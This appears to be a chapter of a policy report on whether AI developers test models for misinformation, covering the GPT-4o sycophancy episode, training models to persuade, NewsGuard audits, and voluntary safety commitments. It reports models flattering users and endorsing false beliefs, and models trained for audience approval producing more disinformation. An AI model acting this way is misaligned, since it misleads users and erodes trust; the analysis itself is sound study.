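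Developers could cheat by training on the benchmark's public questions. Artificial Analysis keeps other questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign of widespread cheating. But the benchmark tests recall of specialist facts, so a model could rank first on it and still write false notices about Mill Road.

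### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can also reward sycophancy, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

During post-training, OpenAI rates a model's responses using several signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that rate well. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so giving their ratings more weight probably made the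 model more agreeable.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. It therefore weighed good results against a few testers' misgivings, and released the update. A test that counted how often the model endorsed a user's false belief might have given those testers measurements to support their concern.

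OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings were good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches directly. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, give more weight to expert testers, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

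User feedback helped cause this problem and then helped OpenAI notice it within days. But exaggerated flattery is easy to spot, and an update that only made the model slightly more likely to confirm users' false beliefs might have stayed in use for months. The episode shows that ratings can mislead a developer, but not how much misinformation resulted, because OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for how much users preferred the update or how often it endorsed false claims.

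### Models trained to win over an audience

Businesses and campaigns can go further than OpenAI did and train a model purely to win people over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

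The models wrote two messages about each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. They used GPT-4o to compare the new messages with the original information and look for false or harmful content, and had people check its judgements.

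The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
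| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stick to the facts. The paper's summary makes the increases sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is correct but amounts to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, although the gain came from Llama and the 22.3% from Qwen.

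The link between winning and lying is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Llama became more popular on social media while producing less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales barely rose, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 of the 1,024 test pitches. Training a model to please an audience seems to make it less accurate fairly often, but false claims don't always help it win.

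The simulated audience is another weakness, since GPT-4o-mini's choices may differ from those of real shoppers and voters. El and Zou checked this for product descriptions, but not for elections or social media. They showed people pairs of descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and people preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

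These results matter for testing before release because customers can train a model after it is released. A developer that checked the original Qwen would have found disinformation in 1.7% of its posts. A marketing agency could then download the model, train it on clicks, and get nearly three times as much disinformation, even if nobody asked for false posts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a similar conflict in experiments with real people. Training and instructions that made chatbots better at changing political opinions also tended to make their claims less accurate. One possible reason is that a chatbot that argues by listing many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. Because of this conflict, a persuasion test should count false statements as well as changed minds. The finding applies to models deliberately pushed to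 persuade and doesn't mean that accurate answers are generally unconvincing.

### Customers who pay for reliability

Business customers have more reason than most people to care about accuracy, and they are better able to check it. A law firm may lose a client if it files a document citing an invented case, and its staff can look up cases. It can also try several models on its own past work before signing a contract.

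Benchmarks for professional work have begun to give accuracy more weight. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis also gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 30% in its finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the general index. These choices suggest that ranking designers expect professional buyers to care about errors, but they are only indirect evidence that such buyers pay more for a reliable model.

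Pressure from businesses probably helps other users too, because developers often sell the same underlying model to everyone. If a bank gets Anthropic or OpenAI to reduce invented figures, a baker who asks the same model for a tax deadline may get a more reliable answer. But businesses push developers to fix the errors that hurt their own business. A bank has little reason to ask whether its chatbot can write propaganda, and a company that uses a model for advertising may prefer a pitch that exaggerates.

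### Public audits

Ordinary customers could learn from independent audits what they can't find out for themselves. The best-known regular audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It chooses false claims that are spreading online and asks leading chatbots about them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt: one that is neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

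| Audit | Chatbots tested | How often they repeated false claims |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | Just over 28% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the rates for August 2024 and August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the rate for January 2026. NewsGuard asks only about false claims in circulation and words some of its prompts to elicit false answers, so a rate of 28% doesn't mean that 28% of a chatbot's ordinary answers are false.

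Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* also reports that chatbots refused 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, and if all the other answers were correct, the share of correct ones rose from 51% to 65%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show a 14-point improvement. With a penalty of 1 point for each false answer, the score would fall slightly, from 33 to 30, and with a penalty of 3 it would fall from −3 to −40. Users who dislike refusals would have welcomed the change despite the increase in false answers.

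Until September 2025, customers couldn't use NewsGuard's audits to choose a chatbot, because NewsGuard published the scores without naming the chatbots. When it first named them that month, Inflection's chatbot had repeated false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity's in 47%. According to The Decoder, Claude did best with 10%, followed by Gemini with 16.67%. Perplexity had debunked every false claim a year earlier, so a customer who had known the 2024 results and chosen Perplexity would have ended up with one of the worst chatbots of 2025.

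These audits are too small to rank chatbots with similar scores. NewsGuard's January and May 2026 audits each used ten false claims with three prompts per claim, which makes 30 answers per chatbot. Gemini's 16.67% is 5 out of 30 and Claude's 10% would be 3 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between Claude and Inflection is far too large to be chance. The overall rate also depends on the news. NewsGuard linked the high rate in its June 2025 audit to a surge of breaking stories, including the war between Israel and Iran.

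A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of test cases, regardless of language or region. That figure includes faults such as poor sourcing, so fewer than 45% of the answers were false.

Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published about two months before the US midterm elections, NPR and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. Chatbots handled them well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Good answers to these questions don't show that a chatbot would give voters the right polling place or registration deadline. Buyers are also less likely to reward accuracy in search summaries, because people see them without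 having chosen a chatbot.

An audit of a released chatbot comes too late to delay that release, but it could lead the developer to test the next one more carefully. It isn't clear from NewsGuard's overall rates whether this has happened. The rate fell from 35% to about 28% after NewsGuard started naming companies, but it had also been 28% in June 2025, when the results were still anonymous. The GPT-4o episode suggests that audits had little influence on release decisions at the time, at least at OpenAI, where even the company's own hallucination tests didn't directly block a launch. Audits would matter more if developers lost large contracts because of poor scores.

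## Whether public promises change what companies do

A developer that can't prove its model is accurate might still win customers by promising to test it. A public promise like this is called a voluntary commitment if no law requires the company to make it. Since 2023, most leading AI companies have made several voluntary commitments about safety.

Economists call a company's promise a credible commitment if other people have good reason to expect the company to keep it even when that becomes inconvenient. The promise has to be specific enough that everyone agrees on what would break it. Outsiders must be able to check whether the company kept it, and the company must stand to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

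A public promise can change what a developer does if outsiders can tell when it is broken and breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model with 300 requests for election misinformation and publish the results on launch day, and signs a contract to pay a charity $10 million if it doesn't. Anyone can check on launch day whether the results are there. If testing delays the launch by a week and the developer loses $5 million for each week of delay, it would rather test than pay the charity. A promise to take election integrity seriously gives the developer no such reason to test, because nobody can say what would break it.

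### What the companies agreed to

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to have both employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses. This testing, known as red-teaming, covers areas including misuse and societal risks. They also promise to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the model's limitations and the safety tests they ran.

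The text never mentions misinformation. Misuse could cover a campaigner's fake posts, but the text's only examples of societal risks for red-teaming are bias and discrimination. A company that ignored false claims could therefore argue that it had kept its word. The text also sets no deadline for the reports. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4, so a company that launched a slightly weaker model had not promised to publish a report on it.

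Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the promises. But he acknowledged that the promises did not specify a response if a company fell short, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

The agreement that deals most directly with misinformation came out of the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and 27 companies signed it. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate's words or actions, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. It doesn't cover text, so it would apply to a fake recording of an election official announcing that a polling station had closed but not to written posts making the same claim. X signed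 the accord, but the false election information that led five US states to complain about Grok in 2024 fell outside it because it was in written answers.

The companies that signed the voluntary accord on AI-generated election deepfakes promised to assess their models for this risk, but they didn't promise to do so before release, publish the results or hold back a model that did badly. The accord excludes models meant mainly for businesses, and its promises ran only to the end of 2024. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord largely symbolic and noted that the companies hadn't promised to ban or remove deepfakes.

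In May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text doesn't mention misinformation, and each company largely decides for itself which risks count as severe. A company can also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

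| | White House, 2023 | Munich, 2024 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Not named | Fake election audio, video and images | Not named |
| Testing | Red-teaming for major releases | Assess models, at no set time | Assess risks before release |
| What outsiders can check | A report on each new model, with no deadline | Whatever the company decides to publish | A safety framework, due by February 2025 |
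| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None | None |

The Seoul promises come closest to a credible commitment, because the companies accepted a deadline and agreed on when they would withhold a model. But a company whose framework leaves out misinformation could release a model that gives voters the wrong election date without breaking its promise.

### How companies scored on the White House promises

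Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

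Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their abstract, though another version of the paper gives 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already closer to the early group's ordinary business. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored 36.7%, while the other six averaged 74.4%. This is consistent with their explanation, but it is weak evidence because Inflection had also lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

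None of the 30 indicators is specifically about misinformation. The table shows the ones that come closest, with one about capabilities for comparison.

| What a company's documents had to show | Companies that got the point (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers the risks listed in the promises | 2 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
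| Discussion of societal risks | 7 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 |
| The model's capabilities | 16 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model, but far fewer published the results of their safety tests. Amazon got the point for societal risks partly because it described testing for political misinformation, while Anthropic got it for tests on subjects such as discrimination. The seven companies that got this point therefore can't be counted as seven that reported on misinformation. Amazon missed the point for adversarial tests because it described its red-teaming without giving the results.

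These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets no points, even though only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The scores can also be too high. Anthropic got four of its 24 points for labelling audio and images, which its models didn't produce. Yes-or-no scoring can also give a week of red-teaming as many points as six months of it. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week.

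Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that most of them were technically keeping most of their promises, but often in a weak form. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards but excluded jailbreaks, so someone who found a way to make a chatbot write false polling notices would have earned nothing.

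Even if the scores measured conduct perfectly, they couldn't show whether the promises caused it, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, and didn't score any company that hadn't. The signatories' 52% average could reflect a gain of two points or 32, depending on whether they would have averaged 50% or 20% without the promises. Some of the conduct came before the promises, since OpenAI finished its six months of safety work on GPT-4 four months before the White House announcement. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

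### The election accord a year later

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the Munich accord in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The 27 signatories had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website or answered the Brennan Center. Across the three chances, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight promises.

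The reviewers rated each company on each promise and kept its best rating from the three reports. They took the companies' claims as true, as the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains. Both choices favour the companies, but the Brennan Center's company ratings (2025) show that only six met the promise to assess their models. Four partly met it, and eleven made no progress or didn't report any. The promise didn't apply to the other six, such as the chip designer Arm.

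Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, which described testing whether its models would help produce disinformation or profile voters and published measurements in June 2024. But the accord didn't cover text models, which are what Anthropic made, so it can't have required those tests. In April 2026, more than a year after the promises expired, Anthropic published its set of 600 election prompts. The company apparently had other reasons to test, perhaps including a wish to avoid embarrassment.

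The Brennan Center also rated OpenAI "met", but only because of an email it received after the US election. OpenAI hadn't mentioned assessing models in its two earlier reports. The email listed a network of outside testers and work by METR and Apollo Research, but the summary in the ratings doesn't mention any test about elections. The Brennan Center rated Microsoft "not met" because the company never mentioned risk evaluations, although Wang and colleagues gave it a point for red-teaming by its own staff. One of these two ratings must therefore reflect Microsoft's testing poorly, probably the Brennan Center's, since a company can easily leave something out of a letter.

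The review also rated Inflection as having met the promise, based on an email describing safety benchmarks and red-teaming. Six months later, Inflection's chatbot had the worst result in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The audit covered false news claims rather than fake election images, so Inflection may have told the truth. But the rating would have badly misled a buyer who took it as a sign that the chatbot was reliable.

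It is also hard to credit the accord with changing much, because companies had already started much of the work. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported at the signing that the accord largely described existing projects. Adobe, for example, had co-founded a group in 2019 to label the origin of images. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, but this doesn't show that the accord worked, since propagandists may have made few serious attempts or voters may have ignored them.

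### What happened after Seoul

The Seoul promises are easier to judge because the frameworks were due by a set date, February 2025. That month, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. More companies had joined by then, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework.

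The other twelve provide the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit began, so the promise can explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Some of those nine companies might have published one anyway, but it seems unlikely that all nine would have done so within about a year without a shared deadline.

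*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from every competitor would have scored only 54%. The paper also found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

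Companies can also weaken a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute strongly favours slowing AI development, so a more neutral reviewer might have graded less harshly. The companies were still publishing fuller frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says these have "weak teeth".

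*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces the problem with these promises to each company defining safety, testing its own model and interpreting the results. This gives companies a reason to lower their standards whenever a competitor does. For example, a developer that could choose its own pass mark for a test on false election notices would have little reason to choose one its model would fail.

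### Late and missing safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. On April 9, Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises to governments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", which it had also told Fortune a week earlier. Google published a model card later that month.

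The White House promises set no deadline, so Google could argue that its report was merely late. But the timing affects testing as well as readers, because a company may launch before its tests are finished unless it has to publish the results on launch day.

OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, weeks after releasing the tool. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. This is consistent with the White House promises, which apply only to models more powerful than the best already available. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. It had never signed the White House promises, but it had signed the Seoul ones, in which companies say they will report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The Seoul promise to report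 has no deadline either.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's rules require new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether Google had published any. Google first answered that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the new version was safe to launch. Both statements may be true, but outsiders couldn't check the second.

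Documentation is often worse for less prominent products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and 23 had no results from outside testers.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the model cards that accompany downloadable models. Many contain only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the developer tested the model. The most common safety topics were information security, weapons of mass destruction and bias. The cards for popular models were no more thorough than those for obscure ones, so developers seem to gain few users by writing a better card.

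### What makes companies keep a promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which AI companies choose whether to commit to being careful. Only companies that break this commitment face a penalty. In the model, this arrangement can encourage care without the over-regulation that can result from penalising every careless company.

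In the two-company game from earlier, a penalty of 1.5 was enough to make both companies test. A promise to test could do the same if breaking it carried the same penalty and it took effect only once both had signed. Both would have a reason to sign, because each would get 3 instead of 2.

If outsiders notice only a quarter of broken promises, the expected penalty falls to 0.375. This is less than the 1 a company gains by rushing, so the promise no longer deters it. If there is no penalty, a company can sign, enjoy the good publicity and rush anyway.

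The chemical industry has a longer record of such promises. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US chemical trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles, but in the programme's early years the association had no outside inspectors and didn't punish companies that ignored the principles. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members with those of other chemical companies over about a decade and found that members improved more slowly.

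King and Lenox could make this comparison because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not the owner had joined. No equivalent record exists for language models. Developers choose which misinformation tests to publish, and nearly all of the largest ones have signed at least one public commitment, so there are few non-signers to compare them with.

The result undermines the idea that membership in Responsible Care shows a company is improving faster than others. It also fits the view, reported by Askell and colleagues, that the nuclear industry's inspection body worked better because a regulator backed it. But the result doesn't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, because companies with worse prospects may have joined because they needed the good publicity.

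### Promises as a first step

Public promises can be useful even without penalties, because they give journalists and employees something to hold a company to. Fortune could accuse Google of breaking a promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Google had made one. An employee who wants another week of testing has a better argument if the chief executive has publicly promised that testing. A company that breaks its promise may suffer little damage to its reputation, but more than if it had promised nothing.

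Governments can also arrange promises much faster than they can pass laws. Several people told Transformer that this made the White House commitments a good first step, because lawmakers could see how a policy worked before making it compulsory. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. Something similar has happened with the Seoul frameworks, which new laws increasingly build into their reporting requirements, according to Stelling and colleagues. If those laws lead to more testing, the promises will have contributed, even if companies kept them badly at first.

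Promises can also make legislation seem less urgent. The Brennan Center complained that the election accord let companies enjoy public goodwill without accounting for what they did afterwards. A lawmaker who believes that companies already test for election misinformation has less reason to require it. It is hard to know whether this has happened, because nobody can observe how soon laws would have passed without the promises.

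The case for promises as a first step toward law is fairly weak for misinformation. Laws that build on the White House or Seoul texts will have the same priorities, and neither text mentions false claims. The Munich accord does mention them, but it expired before it could become a model for much else.

### How researchers could find out

The Munich accord offers a good way to test whether a promise changes conduct, because it covered images but not text, and several signatories, including Google and OpenAI, had models that produced both. Researchers could collect versions of these models from before February 2024, later that year and after the accord expired, then ask each one for the same false notices about voting, as an image and as a written post.

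Suppose the image models' refusal rate rose from 40% to 70% in 2024, while the text models' rate rose from 60% to 75%. General improvements in safety would probably have affected both, so the researchers would subtract the 15-point rise for text from the 30-point rise for images, leaving 15 points that the accord might explain. That explanation would be more convincing if the image models' refusal rate fell in 2025, or if image companies that hadn't signed, such as Midjourney, showed no similar rise.

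Some problems would remain. Deepfakes were in the news throughout 2024, which could have made companies more careful about images even without the accord. A company might also have used the same safeguards for text and images, in which case the subtraction would hide part of the accord's effect. Researchers would need developers' help to run old hosted models, although they could download older open-weight ones.

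Refusal rates also don't show when a company tested its model or whether the results affected the launch. To find out, researchers would need internal records of the date and result of each misinformation test and any change to the model or the release date. Companies could let a trusted outsider read these records in confidence. An effective promise should lead to more tests before launch and more launches delayed because of bad results.

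The next time companies make such a promise, a government could learn still more by picking half of the signatories at random and telling them that an auditor would check whether they had kept it. With only 16 companies, however, even a large effect could be hard to distinguish from chance. If six of the eight audited companies kept the promise and only two of the other eight did, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time. It would be better to pick individual releases at random to audit and tell the company before testing began. Five releases from each company would give 80 cases, although those from the same company would tend to resemble one another.

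## Company safety frameworks compared with legal duties to test

A safety framework is more detailed than most public promises, but a developer can rewrite its framework and can't rewrite a law. It can still lobby against the law, interpret it loosely or keep a product out of the country. If misinformation tests cost a company money and mostly benefit other people, one would expect them to disappear from frameworks sooner than from laws. OpenAI's record fits this expectation, but Google's doesn't.

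### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI rated each leading model low, medium, high or critical on all four, and promised not to release a model that still rated above medium after it had added safeguards. A model rated medium on persuasion if its writing was about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and high if it could sway people as well as a presidential candidate giving speeches.

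OpenAI's risk ratings gave it a reason to test. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, the company tested whether the model's articles on political topics were more persuasive than articles by professional writers. They were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model's text just inside the medium range for persuasion risk. That rating didn't delay the launch, but a high rating would have, unless new safeguards had lowered it.

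Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The company concluded that persuasion doesn't meet them but didn't publish an assessment of persuasion against each one. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply the criteria to the campaigner's three hundred posts about Mill Road.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Mill Road posts |
|---|---|---|
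| Plausible | A believable route from the model to severe harm | The route to lost votes is clear, but not to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly met |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not met |
| Net new | Not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Partly met, since hired writers could do it for more money |
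| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can undo | Met, since nobody can recover a lost vote |

The severity criterion alone excludes most misinformation. Even false claims about vaccines would rarely meet it. About one in five unvaccinated Americans who catch measles is hospitalized, and one to three in every thousand infected children die. If a chatbot's false answers led to 10,000 extra cases among children, roughly 2,000 would be hospitalized and 10 to 30 would die. That might barely count as thousands of grave injuries, but the cases could be spread over years, and nobody could show that one model had caused them.

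In place of the old category, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists guidelines for model behaviour, limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the risks need solutions from society as a whole, and said it was supporting bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI content. Labels work better for images and recordings than for text, because anyone can copy the words of a false notice without the label.

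Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI's motive was simply revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the danger of persuasion depends on the audience, and that it could gravely harm children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their rules just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

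An anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision. He thought usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion because it is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion is indeed ambiguous, because a more persuasive model may also be better at correcting false beliefs. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot can lead people to question conspiracy theories.

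The difficulty of testing for persuasion is a better reason to avoid a strict threshold than to avoid testing. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and several other dangers that don't meet the five criteria into a new group, research categories, and promised to keep developing tests for them. It could have done the same with persuasion. The company still studies persuasion, but the framework no longer requires it to delay a launch if the results are worrying.

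Some of the criticism was about safeguards rather than persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the first and more sensibly structured, but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards barely specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

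The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once people can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a competitor's equally capable model stops only 60, most people whom OpenAI turns away could use the competitor's model. OpenAI's extra strictness would then inconvenience legitimate customers without protecting many people.

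But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than its competitor. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI would also be the one to judge whether the overall risk had increased. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The requirement to announce any change makes that somewhat less likely, because a company that has to explain publicly why it is weakening its safeguards may prefer to keep them.

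The clause covers only the dangers that OpenAI tracks. Persuasion isn't one of them, so OpenAI has no required level of protection against it to relax.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI said it would change the framework again. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to bring monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security together across training and release. It didn't mention persuasion or misinformation in the announcement.

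OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. When it announced on September 1 that Astra had crossed the critical hacking threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version. Its *Safety* news page listed no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. The page did list revised guidelines for model behaviour and a report on disrupting "false front" operations, so OpenAI was still using the tools it had chosen in place of persuasion tests.

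Since hacking prompted the rewrite, there is little reason to expect it to bring persuasion back. A framework also depends on the people who apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google and Anthropic

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, still includes it. A model reaches the danger threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale, compared with what would happen without generative AI.

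Google assesses each new leading model against this threshold before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as giving access to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has gained meaningful new abilities and Google believes these abilities could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Google therefore decides for itself whether an update like the one to Deep Think needs new tests.

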